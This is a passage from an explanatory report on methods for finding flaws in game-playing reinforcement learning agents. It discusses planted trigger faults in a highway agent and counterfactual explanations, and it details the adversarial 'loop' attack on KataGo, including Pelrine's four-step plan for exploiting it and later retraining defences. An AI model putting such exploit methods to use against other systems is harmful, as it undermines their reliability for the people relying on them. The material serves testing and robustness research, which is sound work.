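Recordings show what an agent did, which a language model may describe wrongly, but finding the right moment in a large collection of them is difficult. *ASQ-IT* (Amitai, Avni and Amir, 2023) introduced a tool that returns short video clips matching a user's description. Amitai, Amir and Avni (2024) described the tool more fully under the same title.

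They tested it on a simulated highway. The agent drives a green car among blue ones, with no opponent or winner, so the studies can't show whether the tool helps people judge strategy. But like game-playing agents, this agent learned by reinforcement learning and chooses an action at every step, and its testers have the same problem of finding informative moments. The researchers also built a version for Frogger, a video game in which the player guides a frog across a road and a river.

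### Describing a clip

Before anyone can search, a program runs the agent many times and records it. Someone who knows the domain defines predicates, statements that are true or false of each frame, such as "in lane 1" or "behind another car". The program uses the cars' positions to work out which predicates are true in each frame, so nobody has to label the video by hand.

The researchers first let people ask for clips in their own words. Requests such as "The Frog can jump longer" were too vague for a program to use, so the researchers replaced free text with drop-down menus. Users choose conditions for a clip's first and last frames and can also constrain what happens in between. The menus for the highway environment allow 30,000 different queries.

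Forty people recruited online tried the highway menus and answered six multiple-choice questions about them. About 90% chose the right answer on four of the questions. Most mistakes came from confusing "behind" with "in front of" or ignoring the constraint. The study shows that people without training in logic can read the form, but recognising the right query among four options is easier than thinking of a useful one.

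### From the form to a formula

ASQ-IT translates each form into linear temporal logic over finite traces, a notation for describing how things change over a sequence that ends. A condition on its own applies to the first frame. Four operators refer to later frames:

- X p means that p is true in the next frame.
- F p means that p is true in this frame or a later one ("eventually").
- G p means that p is true from this frame to the end ("always").
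- p U q means that p stays true until q becomes true.

Suppose a user wants to see the car start in lane 1 behind another car, stop being behind a car at some point, and finish in lane 4. They choose "lane 1" and "behind" for the start, "lane 4" for the end, and the constraint that "behind" changes. With ∧ for "and" and ¬ for "not", the formula is:

lane-1 ∧ behind ∧ F ¬behind ∧ F G lane-4

The last part requires a point after which the car is always in lane 4. Because the clip ends, this just means that the car is in lane 4 in the last frame. Here is how the formula applies to three invented clips:

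| Clip | Frame 1 | Frame 2 | Frame 3 | Frame 4 | Match? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Lane 1, behind | Lane 2 | Lane 3 | Lane 4 | Yes |
| B | Lane 1, behind | Lane 2, behind | Lane 3, behind | Lane 4, behind | No, it is always behind a car |
| C | Lane 1, behind | Lane 2 | Lane 3 | Lane 3 | No, it ends in lane 3 |

If the user changes the constraint to "behind stays constant", the formula becomes lane-1 ∧ behind ∧ X(behind U lane-4), which now matches clip B but not clip A.

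The program reads a recording forwards until it reaches a frame where a matching clip could end, then reads backwards to find where the clip starts. In a test with ten queries, this search took 0.19 seconds on average, and preparing the formula and the video took about 1.5 seconds more.

The query rules for the Tug of War agent described false predictions, but an ASQ-IT query describes behaviour that may be good. The user therefore has to watch the clips and judge whether the behaviour is flawed. The tool has no access to the agent's predictions and can't reveal an inference flaw that doesn't change the agent's actions.

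A query can also exclude the failure the user is looking for. One participant asked for clips that ended in lane 1, partly to see whether the agent would crash on the way. The experimenter had to explain that the tool returns only clips in which the agent reaches that lane. Someone looking for crashes should leave the agent's final lane unspecified.

### Looking for a planted trigger

To test whether the tool helps people find faults, Amitai and colleagues made faulty agents by joining two trained policies. The first policy drives normally until a trigger event, when the second takes over. In one agent, the second policy heads for the top lane. In the other, it tries to hit other cars, and it takes over when the agent's car is in lane 2 and above another car on the screen.

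The participants were 13 graduate students who had each taken at least one course in AI or machine learning. Eight used ASQ-IT. The other five used HIGHLIGHTS, a program published by Dan Amir and Ofra Amir in 2018 that chooses clips for the viewer. It looks for states in which the agent's choice of action matters most, measured by the gap between its highest and lowest estimates:

importance(s) = max Q(s, a) − min Q(s, a)

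Q(s, a) is again the agent's estimate of an action's value. The version in this study also avoided clips that were too similar. Participants could move backwards and forwards through 40 clips, sorted by importance, but couldn't ask for others.

Each person worked for about 45 minutes with one of the researchers present, thinking aloud as they completed three tasks:

1. **Elimination.** They used their tool to find the top-lane agent's trigger among four options.
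2. **Hypothesis.** They watched two clips of the colliding agent, learned that its fault was trying to hit cars, and suggested what might trigger it.
3. **Verification.** They used their tool to test their suggestions and gave a final answer.

All eight ASQ-IT users solved the elimination task by querying the options one at a time. The HIGHLIGHTS users had to watch whatever came next and mostly chose the option they had seen most often. Amitai and colleagues don't report how many HIGHLIGHTS users were right.

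### Scores, revisions and satisfaction

For the colliding agent, an unrelated answer scored 0 points, a partly correct answer scored 1, and the exact trigger scored 3. In the hypothesis task, people could also score 2 by including the exact trigger among several suggestions.

| | ASQ-IT (8 people) | HIGHLIGHTS (5 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Suggested the exact trigger in the hypothesis task | 2 | 4 |
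| Average score in the hypothesis task | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Gave the exact trigger as their final answer | 4 | 1 |
| Average final score | 1.88 | 1.4 |

Four of the eight ASQ-IT users finished with a correct answer, compared with one of the five HIGHLIGHTS users, which is very weak evidence of an advantage for ASQ-IT (Fisher's exact test, p ≈ 0.56). Scores rose by an average of 0.88 in the ASQ-IT group and fell by 0.6 in the HIGHLIGHTS group, but the HIGHLIGHTS group started higher and had less room to improve. Three of its members began with 2 points, a score that wasn't available for the final answer, so they could only rise to 3 or fall to 1 or 0.

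Everyone had seen the same two clips of the colliding agent before using either tool on it, but the groups already differed in the causes they suggested. HIGHLIGHTS users stayed close to the examples they had seen, while three ASQ-IT users suggested other kinds of cause, such as the car's speed. Their experience in the first task may have affected their suggestions. The groups were also small, so the HIGHLIGHTS users may just have been better at the task.

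Six of the eight ASQ-IT users revised their hypotheses during verification; four improved their scores and two stayed the same. Only one HIGHLIGHTS user revised hers, and it lowered her score. Three of the four HIGHLIGHTS users who had suggested the exact trigger gave it up for a more general answer that was only partly right. Four of the five ASQ-IT users who thought of the exact trigger at any stage kept it.

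ASQ-IT users also reported higher satisfaction. All five HIGHLIGHTS users complained of a lack of control, and four said it was difficult to confirm or reject their ideas. But a satisfied user hasn't necessarily found the fault. One ASQ-IT user became more confident in an answer that was only partly correct.

### Why the groups differed

ASQ-IT users did better than HIGHLIGHTS users even though they watched fewer clips during verification, an average of 30 compared with 47. One ASQ-IT user found the trigger with two queries and eight clips. The HIGHLIGHTS user who watched the most clips, 108, lost a point. This user said that even 100 videos wouldn't help, because they kept showing the same behaviour and the user needed evidence against the hypothesis.

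Control over the query is a better explanation. To establish that the trigger needs both lane 2 and a car below, a tester has to see what happens when only one of these conditions holds:

| | Above another car | Not above another car |
|---|---|---|
| In lane 2 | Tries to collide | Drives normally |
| In another lane | Drives normally | Drives normally |

One ASQ-IT user, A3, first asked for clips with both conditions, and the car seemed to lose control. A3 then removed the lane from the query, but most of the results still showed lane 2, so A3 asked for clips that started in lane 3 and ended in lane 4. Finally, A3 tested lane 2 on its own and rejected it as the trigger.

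HIGHLIGHTS users couldn't request these comparisons. They also said that the clips often showed the moments before a crash but left out the event that had caused the change. This is because the program chooses moments when one action is much better than another, which may be true just before a crash but not when the triggering event happens.

Amitai and colleagues also describe ASQ-IT users as more engaged. These users proposed nine new hypotheses during verification, compared with one in the HIGHLIGHTS group. But the two groups made about the same number of observations per person over the whole session (10.9 and 11.6), so ASQ-IT users don't seem to have been paying closer attention. They may have proposed more hypotheses because they could test them.

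The study can't fully separate control from engagement. Researchers could separate the two by pairing participants, with one person writing queries and the other watching the same clips in the same order. If both did equally well, the benefit would come from seeing the clips rather than choosing them.

The choice of fault also favoured ASQ-IT. The fault's trigger combined a lane with a position relative to another car, and the menus offered exactly these two kinds of condition. Participants in the earlier usability study had wanted to specify speed and distance, which the menus didn't include. If the fault had depended on speed, ASQ-IT users might have done no better than the others.

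### Altered screens in Space Invaders

In *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning*, Olson, Khanna and colleagues (2021) gave an agent a flaw that people couldn't see by watching it play. The game was Space Invaders, in which the player moves a ship along the bottom of the screen and shoots at approaching aliens. The researchers trained one agent normally and another with its own ship hidden from its view. The two agents had nearly equal average scores.

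The researchers had first tried hiding other things from the agent. When they hid half the screen, the agent played only in the half it could see, and when they hid the bullets, it spent most of the game under the barriers. Both faults were too easy to notice. Hiding the barriers made no difference because the agent learned where they were. The researchers couldn't train an agent to play well with the aliens hidden.

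Their tool shows people a counterfactual state, which is a slightly altered screen on which the agent would choose a different action. For example, an agent that is moving left and shooting might move right if one alien were missing. To create this screen, the program searches for a code z that minimises:

‖z − z₀‖² + log(1 − π(a′))

Here z₀ is the code for the original screen, and π(a′) is the probability that the agent would take the other action. The first term keeps the change small, and the second falls as the other action becomes more likely. A neural network then draws the new screen. The tool displays it next to the original and highlights the differences.

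Sixty people who weren't experts in machine learning played the game for five minutes and then watched a video of each agent. They knew that one agent had a faulty sensor, and they had to say which one it was and whether it couldn't see the aliens, the bullets, the ship or the barriers. They then examined ten examples from each agent and answered again. Half the participants saw the generated screens. The others saw real screens, each chosen from a collection of 25 million as the most similar one on which the agent had acted differently.

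| 30 people in each group | Generated screens | Similar real screens |
|---|---|---|
| Picked the faulty agent before seeing examples | 57% | 63% |
| Picked the faulty agent afterwards | 90% | 47% |
| Also named the fault afterwards | 60% | 17% |

The rise from 57% to 90% is in the share of users who picked the faulty agent out of two, where guessing would be right half the time. The 60% result for also naming the fault is more impressive, because nobody had done both from the videos and guessing both answers would succeed only 12.5% of the time.

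The generated screens contained a useful clue, because they sometimes altered the ship in examples from the normal agent but never in those from the faulty hidden-ship agent. *GANterfactual-RL* (2023) found the same contrast with another way of generating screens.

The real screens often differed from the original in many ways at once, and some showed the ship in a new place, which hid the clue. After people saw these screens, the number who picked the wrong agent stayed at nine, but the number who couldn't tell rose from two to seven. The poor examples seem to have made people less certain without persuading them of the wrong answer.

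Participants in this study couldn't search for examples. The program chose both the screens and the alternative actions, partly because many alternative actions produced no visible change. So people can identify a fault without choosing the examples themselves if the system happens to show them the right evidence.

### Frogger agents with known limits

Sequeira and Gervasio (2019), in *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, studied which automatically chosen clips give people an accurate picture of an agent. They trained three agents to play Frogger. One had a range of vision tuned for good play. The high-vision agent could see cars from much further away, which turned out to be a handicap. The fear-water agent had normal vision but received a penalty of 10,000 instead of 200 for dying in the river. These are the results from 2,000 test games with each agent:

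| Agent | Average level reached | Lives lost in the river | Lives lost to cars | Lives lost by running out of moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimised | 4.6 | 2,395 | 1,051 | 14 |
| High-vision | 2.0 | 411 | 888 | 3,027 |
| Fear-water | 1.0 | 0 | 3,604 | 2,396 |

Unlike the hidden ship in Space Invaders, these faults clearly reduced performance. A tester could see from the average level that something was wrong, and could guess the fear-water agent's fault because it never died in the river.

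In an online study, people watched clips that a program had chosen in different ways and judged what each agent could do. Clips of only good or only bad moments gave them false expectations. A mixture of common and rare situations gave a more accurate impression of an agent's general ability, and short sequences that began in difficulty and ended in success helped show its strategy. HIGHLIGHTS is only one way of choosing clips, so its weak results don't show that other ways would also do poorly. A program that looked for rare situations might have shown the highway agent's trigger more often.

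### What planted faults can show

But the percentages don't measure how often people would find hidden flaws. Olson and colleagues chose the hidden ship after rejecting faults that were easy to see, which made it a good test of their tool but not a typical fault. The highway trigger was unusually clear-cut, because the second policy took over whenever two exact conditions held. Flaws left by training may appear only some of the time, or depend on conditions that no menu includes.

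Researchers can make planted faults more realistic by changing how an agent learns and letting training produce the bad behaviour, as Sequeira and Gervasio did with the river penalty. Rachum, Amitai and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating RL Explainability Methods by How Much They Help Fix Bugs*, propose more faults of this kind for a benchmark that would score explanations by how well they help someone repair an agent. One uses the discount factor, the number by which an agent multiplies a future reward for each step of delay. Suppose a treasure worth 10 is four steps away and one worth 1 is a single step away:

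| Discount factor | Value of large treasure | Value of small treasure |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 10 × 0.99⁴ ≈ 9.61 | 1 × 0.99 = 0.99 |
| 0.3 | 10 × 0.3⁴ ≈ 0.08 | 1 × 0.3 = 0.3 |

With the lower factor, the agent learns to prefer the small treasure. A developer could easily make this mistake, and the resulting behaviour has no single trigger. But Rachum and colleagues acknowledge that success on their planted faults would be evidence only about those kinds of fault. They suggest collecting real faults from incident reports and software issue trackers, although many are hard to separate from the projects where they arose.

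Participants in the highway and Space Invaders studies also knew that there was something to find, an advantage that more realistic faults wouldn't remove. Someone testing an ordinary agent doesn't know whether it has a serious flaw, so they also have to decide when to stop looking.

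## A strong Go player testing KataGo by playing against it

KataGo, the strongest openly available program for the board game Go, had a serious flaw that nobody had planted, unlike the flaws in the highway and Space Invaders agents. People used KataGo for about three years before anyone exploited the flaw. A research team exposed it by training a second program to beat KataGo. Kellin Pelrine, an AI researcher on the team and a strong amateur player, then studied that program's games and learned to beat KataGo himself.

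### Groups, liberties and loops

Two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid. Neighbouring stones of one colour form a group, and the empty points next to the group are its liberties. A player captures a group by filling its last liberty. An opponent can't normally capture a group that encloses two separate empty spaces, called eyes, because they would have to fill both at once. The player who controls more of the board at the end wins.

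When one of KataGo's groups forms a large closed loop around enemy stones, KataGo rates the group as almost impossible to capture, even when the opponent is close to capturing it. The opponent can surround the loop from outside and fill its liberties while KataGo plays elsewhere.

David Wu, who created KataGo, suspects that its neural network counts some liberties more than once. He explained this in the discussion of *Go has been un-solved*, an online post about the attack. The network passes information between neighbouring points, so it can add up liberties along a chain of stones. If the chain forms a loop, the network can keep going round and count the same liberties again. Three circuits of a loop with four liberties would give a total of twelve.

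Wu was more than 70% confident that this was broadly right. He also thought that large loops in real danger occur in fewer than one game in 1,000, so training put little pressure on the network to learn a better method.

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) provide evidence in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* that the loop itself matters. They took a position from a real game and broke the loop by changing the colour of one stone. This changed the score by at most one point and left the best move the same, but many versions of KataGo evaluated the two positions completely differently. The comparison works like the symmetry rules for Tug of War.

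### A program trained to beat KataGo

The project grew out of a board position that team member Michael Dennis composed by hand. Wang and colleagues show one such position, in which Black can always win by reconnecting any two groups that White tries to separate. When KataGo played both sides, it lost 40% of the games as Black. But such a position would rarely arise in a real game, so the team wanted an opponent that could lead KataGo into trouble from an empty board.

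The researchers trained an adversary, a program built only to beat one particular opponent. It learned from games against fixed copies of KataGo, rather than by playing against itself as KataGo had. It could query KataGo's network for the moves it rated highest in any position, but had no access to the network's internal numbers.

The first adversary exploited the end of the game, which comes when both players pass. It took one corner and scattered a few stones through KataGo's territory. KataGo then passed, even though those stones cost it nearly all its territory under the computer scoring rules. The team fixed this by preventing KataGo from passing while the result could still change, and the adversary lost every game against the patched version.

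The team then trained a new adversary against the patched KataGo, and it discovered the loop attack. Training it took about 14% as much computing as training KataGo. Its results depended on how many visits KataGo searched, which is roughly the number of positions it examined before each move. Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is already stronger than any person at 128 visits.

| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Adversary's wins |
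|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

More search helped KataGo but did not remove the flaw. The researchers took five positions from games it had lost at a million visits, each at the last point where it could still have won. Even with a billion visits, it chose a losing move in all five.

KataGo's own estimates give some warning, though often too late. *Game analysis*, a page on the project's website, follows them through one game in which the adversary captured the loop at move 273:

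| Move | KataGo's estimated chance of winning |
|---|---|
| 248 | 91% |
| 250 | Under 1% |
| 254 | Over 99% |
| 266 | Under 1% |
| 268 | 99% |
| 272 | Under 1% |

The Tug of War developers looked for sudden drops in their agent's estimates. A tester who did the same would go straight to this part of the game, but only after someone had played the game.

### How Pelrine learned the attack

Pelrine is a 6 dan player, an expert amateur rank. He studied the adversary's game records and worked out what it was doing. In one game, KataGo's estimated chance of winning passed 90% by move 9 because the adversary's opening was so poor. At move 20, the adversary began building a small group that a good player would consider lost. KataGo surrounded it, and from move 74 the adversary slowly surrounded KataGo's surrounding stones. KataGo could have saved them at any point until move 189. Pelrine thought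 that even a player with only a few months' experience might have found the saving move.

The team's expert also sampled about 200 games from different stages of the adversary's training. He could not describe a consistent strategy in the earliest wins. Later the adversary attacked large groups with few liberties, and it settled on loops only around halfway through training. Someone who studied only the early games might not have learned anything they could use.

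Pelrine turned what he had seen into a plan:

1. Build a group and lure the program into surrounding it with a loop.
2. Surround the loop.
3. Make the capture certain before the program defends.
4. Hold enough of the rest of the board for the capture to win the game.

He then played without computer help. These are the results that Wang and colleagues and the project page *Human games* report:

| Opponent | Conditions | Pelrine's result |
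|---|---|---|
| JBXKata005, a KataGo-based program and the strongest available on the KGS server | Normal game | Won 14 of 15 |
| JBXKata005 | Program starts with 3, 5 or 9 extra stones | Won in all three conditions |
| KataGo | 100,000 visits | Won the recorded game |
| Leela Zero, another Go program | 100,000 visits | Won the recorded game |
| Leela Zero | 4,096 visits | Won 6 of 9 |

In his one loss to JBXKata005, Pelrine captured the loop, but the program still had enough points to win. The nine-stone result is especially striking because a professional with that advantage would almost never lose to anyone.

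*Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* (Gleave, McLean and colleagues, 2023) dates Pelrine's victory over KataGo to 2022. The recorded game at 100,000 visits probably came slightly later, because it used a network announced on the KataGo training site on 7 January 2023.

Pelrine's wins over Leela Zero suggest that he understood the weakness and wasn't just copying moves. The adversary had trained only against KataGo and won just 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero. The two sets of games used different amounts of search, so the win rates aren't directly comparable. But Pelrine could adjust his plan to a new opponent, while the adversary kept predicting the moves KataGo would make. Other players have since used the attack against Leela Zero and three more Go programs.

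### The novice who beat the adversary

Tony Wang, the paper's first author, is a novice at Go. He beat the loop adversary twice, by 36.5 and 65.5 points, and beat the earlier passing adversary twice by more than 250 points. The team also let the public play the loop adversary online for a month, and it earned a rank of about 17 kyu, a beginner's level. A novice can therefore beat an adversary that can beat KataGo, even though KataGo can beat top professionals. The adversary was at a disadvantage against people because it predicted their moves as if they were KataGo.

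A news article, *Champion Model Is No Go*, adds that Wang, the novice, couldn't beat KataGo with the adversary's strategy. This claim rests on the article, because the researchers' own accounts of Wang's games describe only his wins over the two adversaries. The claim also concerns the passing attack, and Pelrine used a different one, so comparing the two players also means comparing two attacks.

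The claim is still plausible. Wang only had to play sensible beginner's Go to beat the adversary, but a player who wants to beat KataGo with a loop has to keep the score within reach for a hundred moves or more, judge whether the loop can still escape, and time the capture. Someone who has only seen the attack may not be able to do any of this.

### Whether players had noticed the error before

Wang and colleagues didn't know that Go programs misjudge loops until after they had trained the adversary. Wu already knew, and later recalled that other programs had a lot of trouble with such positions when he tested them a couple of years earlier. But apparently nobody realised that an opponent could force the error in game after game.

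Players and developers had found several other weaknesses. Go programs misread ladders, which are long zigzag chases whose outcome depends on stones far across the board. They sometimes overlooked that a very large group could be captured immediately, and they made mistakes in a complicated opening called the Flying Dagger. Wu had dealt with these weaknesses in KataGo by giving the network extra information or adding positions to its training.

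Ladders and openings come up constantly in normal games, so people had many chances to see the errors. Large loops are much rarer, and Wu says a notable case appears in top professional play only once every few years. The attack also begins with moves that look bad and give KataGo a huge lead, so a player trying to win in the usual way would have no reason to continue.

KataGo had been public since 2019, and many enthusiasts and professionals played against it and used it to analyse games. They didn't find the attack, so years of ordinary expert play can miss a serious flaw. This is weaker evidence about experts who deliberately look for flaws, because most of these users were probably trying to improve their own Go, and nobody knows how many tried to break the program.

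### Retraining and new attacks

In December 2022, Wu began starting 0.08% of KataGo's training games from positions that contained loops. By May 2023, the original adversary had lost all 400 games against a new KataGo network at 1,600 visits. The researchers then trained the adversary further against the improved networks, and it began winning again with a slightly different loop.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defence on later networks and tried two others. In one, they trained KataGo and an adversary in turn for nine rounds, so that each learned to beat the latest version of the other. For the other, they built a new Go agent around a vision transformer, a type of network that doesn't rely on passing information between neighbouring points. In every case, they then trained adversaries against the defended agent:

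| Defended agent | Attack | Agent's visits | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, May 2023 | Loop | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, May 2023 | Loop | 100,000 | 17.5% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Loop | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Loop | 65,536 | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Larger loop | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Loop, final-round adversary | 65,536 | 42% |
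| KataGo after nine rounds | Loop, new adversary | 512 | 81% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Loop, new adversary | 4,096 | 4% |
| Transformer agent | Loop | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences made attacks harder, and some adversaries did poorly when the agent searched more, but every defended agent still lost to some kind of loop. The transformer result also counts against part of Wu's explanation, because the new design should have avoided the error if it came only from passing counts between neighbours. His point about rarity still holds, because the transformer agent also learned from games against itself.

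In a comment on *Beyond the Board*, a summary of this work, Wu explains that retraining fixes so little because what a network learns about one kind of loop doesn't carry over well to others. Loops can differ in size, in whether they have an eye, in the strength of the group inside, and in many other ways. An adversary needs only one kind that works, so each successful attack reveals a small part of the problem.

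The gift attack exploits a different weakness. Most versions of Go have a superko rule, which forbids a move that recreates an earlier board position. The adversary sets up a shape in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones and then needs to take one back. The rule forbids that capture, so a group that KataGo should have killed survives.

Wu found that the network's predictions for these positions stayed the same when he changed the superko rule. He thinks the network learned that the rule almost never matters and missed the one shape in which it does. The mistake takes only two or three moves, so extra search corrects it more easily than it corrects a mistake involving a loop.

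A human opponent exposed another weakness in the transformer agent. The team had invited two professionals to test its strength, and the agent won two of the three games. *Adversarial policies in Go* describes how one of the professionals, Ryan Li, began the Flying Dagger opening at move 8. The agent had never trained on the positions that Wu used to correct KataGo, and KataGo's old weakness seems to have come back. A player who knows earlier programs' mistakes can check for them within a few moves.

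### Pelrine's attempts at the newer attacks

Pelrine also tried to reproduce three of the later attacks against the December 2023 network. According to the project page *Positional adversarial training*, they differed greatly in difficulty:

| Attack | Strongest setting at which he won | Failed attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Gift | 1 visit | Several, including at 256 and 512 visits |
| Loop | 512 visits | More than 20 before his first win |
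| Larger loop | 4,096 visits | 2 before his first win |

These attempts are better evidence than the novice's games of the difference between seeing a flaw and understanding it, because the player is the same throughout. Pelrine could build and surround the loop that took more than 20 attempts, but KataGo kept defending in time. He eventually succeeded by timing his moves so that KataGo's last chance to save the loop came just after he had captured some other valuable stones. KataGo played elsewhere and lost the loop. The general plan hadn't been enough, and he discovered the need for this timing only by playing.

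He never worked out what else the gift attack needed at higher search. He could build the right shapes and keep the rest of the board stable, but KataGo didn't offer the stones. The team suspects the attack also depends on how KataGo values moves elsewhere on the board, which a person can't easily see or control.

### KataGo in 2025 and 2026

The latest KataGo network targeted in these published attacks dates from May 2024. Nobody appears to have published an adversary newly trained against the networks of 2025 or 2026, so it isn't known whether they still misjudge loops. By 2026, KataGo had added support for transformers, which its developers describe as generally much stronger for the same amount of computation. Tseng and colleagues' results give no reason to expect that transformers alone will remove the weakness.

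In 2026, the leading professional Shin Jin-seo reportedly beat KataGo by two games to one with a two-stone handicap, apparently without using a loop. The result gives some indication of how far ahead of people KataGo is, but it doesn't show whether the flaw remains.

### How much one player's success can support

One game is enough to prove that a behavioural failure exists. Anyone can replay Pelrine's records and see that KataGo could have saved its stones but didn't. His 14 wins in 15 games also show that he could produce the failure reliably. If the games were independent, the 95% confidence interval for his win rate would run from about 68% to 99.8%. But that range applies only to Pelrine against one version of KataGo, so we can't use it to estimate how other experts would do.

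His success is much weaker evidence that experts can discover such flaws by playing, because the adversary had already found the weakness after more than 2,000 GPU-days of computing. Commenters on *Go has been un-solved* disagreed about who deserved the credit. One stressed that a training program had found the strategy using a great deal of computing. Another replied that chess players also prepare with computers, and that Pelrine still had to understand the idea and apply it to new positions. Both contributions mattered for testing, since the program found a failure that years of human play had missed, and Pelrine turned it into a strategy that other people could try on other agents.

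A program may also survive an attack for the wrong reason. One early version of KataGo resisted an attack that beat stronger versions. Wang and colleagues think it was no better at judging the danger but made more defensive moves when it was ahead, some of which happened to save it.

An expert's failure to win proves even less. Pelrine knew exactly how the gift attack worked but couldn't make it succeed at 512 visits, even though the adversary won 91% of its games against the same network at that setting.

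## How expertise and search strategy affected what people found

The people in the six cases had very different knowledge and began their searches in different places:

| Case | Who tested, and what they knew | Where they looked first | Sign that something was wrong | Flaws found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarCraft replays | Students who played casually; professionals who reviewed AlphaStar | Fights and other visible events | A move they didn't expect | Weak strategy |
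| Tug of War search trees | Five developers who knew the agent and the game | Lost games, just before the estimated chance of winning fell | A broken rule of the game, or two predictions that disagreed | Inference flaws |
| Query rules | Developers, then seven AI students new to the game | One lost game | A match with a rule | Inference flaws |
| Fixed review procedure | 65 strategy-game players with no AI training | Two decisions chosen by the researchers | A surprising action or an implausible prediction | Inference flaws, mostly exaggerated |
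| Highway clips | 13 graduate students with some AI training | Clips of a suspected cause, or clips chosen by a program | A change in how the car drove | A planted fault |
| KataGo | One AI researcher who was also a strong amateur player | Games that another program had won against KataGo | Stones that KataGo could have saved but didn't | A repeatable behavioural failure |

### What each way of searching finds and misses

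The Tug of War developers started with games the agent had lost, both when they browsed search trees and when they wrote rules. Lost games often contain positions that were rare in the agent's training. In the rule study, Lam and colleagues noticed that the agent predicted rising base health most often when its own base was low on health. But a strong agent rarely loses, so testers have few defeats to examine, and a flaw that no opponent exploits may never cause a loss. KataGo's users had this problem for about three years.

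Testers can narrow the search within a game by finding a drop in the agent's estimated chance of winning and working backwards to the mistake. This works when the estimate eventually reflects the mistake, even if too late to save the game, as often happened with KataGo's loops. It misses false predictions that leave the estimate steady, and it can't help if the estimate stays wrong throughout the game.

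Checking rules doesn't depend on a defeat or a drop, so a tester can also run the same rule on games the agent won and count every time it matches. This makes it the best of these methods for finding impossible predictions, but it misses predictions that are possible but wrong, and any kind of error nobody has thought to describe.

Once a rule has matched, the tester can change one part of it and run it again. The developers did this when they replaced Immortals with Banelings and got far fewer matches. These variations show how far an error extends and can suggest a cause, but they can also take time away from looking for other kinds of error.

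To establish when a failure occurs, people also have to look for cases that could disprove their explanation. The highway users who could request their own clips removed one suspected condition at a time and checked whether the car still misbehaved, so they could reject explanations that fitted the first few examples. But they already knew that the agent had a fault and what the fault made it do. This method requires a suspicion to test, and concentrating on one may cause people to overlook an unrelated failure.

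Trying a known weakness on a new agent is the quickest check, if the tester has the skill to carry it out. One professional showed in a few moves that a new Go program had trouble with the same opening as earlier programs. A successful attempt proves that the weakness is still there, but a failed one is hard to interpret, as Pelrine found when he couldn't reproduce an attack that worked for a program. This strategy also reveals little that is new beyond variants of the known weakness.

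None of the six cases compared strategies, such as starting from defeats or writing rules, on the same agent, so they don't show which strategy works best. The developers combined these two. They noticed base health rising in a lost game, turned that observation into a rule, and then varied the rule.

### Knowledge of the agent, the game and testing

Knowledge of the agent helps people decide where to look, knowledge of the game helps them recognise a bad move or an unlikely prediction, and knowledge of testing helps them choose the next comparison. The six cases rarely show these effects separately, because people often had more than one kind of knowledge. Research on ordinary software distinguishes them more clearly.

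Itkonen, Mäntylä and Lassenius (2012), in *The Role of the Tester's Knowledge in Exploratory Software Testing*, filmed eight professionals testing their companies' products, which included software for designing buildings and managing electricity networks. In exploratory testing, people design each test in response to earlier results instead of following a script, much as they do with interactive tools for testing game-playing agents. Only three of the professionals were mainly testers, and the other five were experts in the product or its field.

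Over 12 sessions, the testers thought aloud and found 88 different failures. For each one, the researchers judged which type of knowledge had mattered most in recognising it:

| Main knowledge used | Failures | Share that were incorrect results | Share that needed at most one condition to trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain: the subject and the users' work | 20 | 45% | 80% |
| System: how this product works and has failed before | 41 | 20% | 46% |
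| Generic: what most software professionals would notice | 27 | 4% | 48% |

Domain knowledge corresponds to knowing the game, and system knowledge roughly to knowing the agent. Generic knowledge was enough to recognise a crash or a badly printed page. The closest equivalent in Tug of War is recognising that a base can't have negative health. These categories don't measure skill in designing tests.

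The share of incorrect results is the most useful comparison for game-playing agents. One tester found that a filter in an engineering program worked but used the wrong part number, and thought a novice would have had trouble noticing. Similarly, a false prediction about a fight in Tug of War may look reasonable to someone who doesn't know which units should win. This may be why the seven AI students, who were new to the game, wrote only one rule about which units beat which.

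Most failures that depended on domain knowledge were easy to trigger. Itkonen and colleagues took this as support for letting domain experts test software, even with little training in testing. But harder failures may have remained hidden because these testers didn't try complicated combinations. The planted highway fault appeared only when two conditions held at once, and KataGo's loop took a long plan to set up, so domain knowledge alone would probably not have been enough to find either.

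The testers also used their memory of past failures. One saw an empty date printed as 1 January 1970 and recognised the fault from another part of the same product. Another knew that very long entries had caused failures in the system before, so he entered the longest text a field would accept and quickly found that the end of it appeared in a different window. Go players do something similar when they try an opening that defeated an earlier program.

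Eighteen of the 88 failures were in parts of the software the tester wasn't trying to test. Itkonen and colleagues call these windfall failures. Testers found them while preparing data, following a hunch or investigating something else. Similarly, in the rule study, the developers were checking whether the opponent's top base gained health, and one of the matching predictions also showed the agent's bottom base gaining health, which the rule didn't cover. Testers would miss this kind of discovery if they only counted matches, and a strict review procedure could discourage it too.

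The figures of 20, 41 and 27 depend on which failures the products contained, and many failures needed more than one type of knowledge, so the figures don't measure how valuable each type is. One researcher did most of the coding alone. The testers' managers had recommended them as good testers, so the study can't show how much better they were than novices.

### Experiments that compared experts with novices

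In experiments summarised by Itkonen and colleagues, Poon and colleagues asked experienced and inexperienced testers to identify the categories of case that a set of tests should cover. The experienced testers identified more categories and made fewer mistakes overall, but more of certain kinds. Checklists reduced every type of mistake. Similarly, in the CheckList study of language systems, a list of things to test accounted for most of the improvement.

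Galletta and colleagues tested how knowledge of the subject and knowledge of the tool each affected people's ability to find errors in spreadsheets. They compared accounting experts with accounting novices, and spreadsheet experts with spreadsheet novices. Either kind of expertise helped, but people who had both did far better than everyone else.

Nielsen (1992), in *Finding Usability Problems Through Heuristic Evaluation*, found a similar pattern among people who inspected user interfaces. They judged each interface against a list of general principles, such as giving users a clear way to exit. Nielsen and Landauer (1993), in *A Mathematical Model of the Finding of Usability Problems*, report the results for a telephone banking system with 16 known problems:

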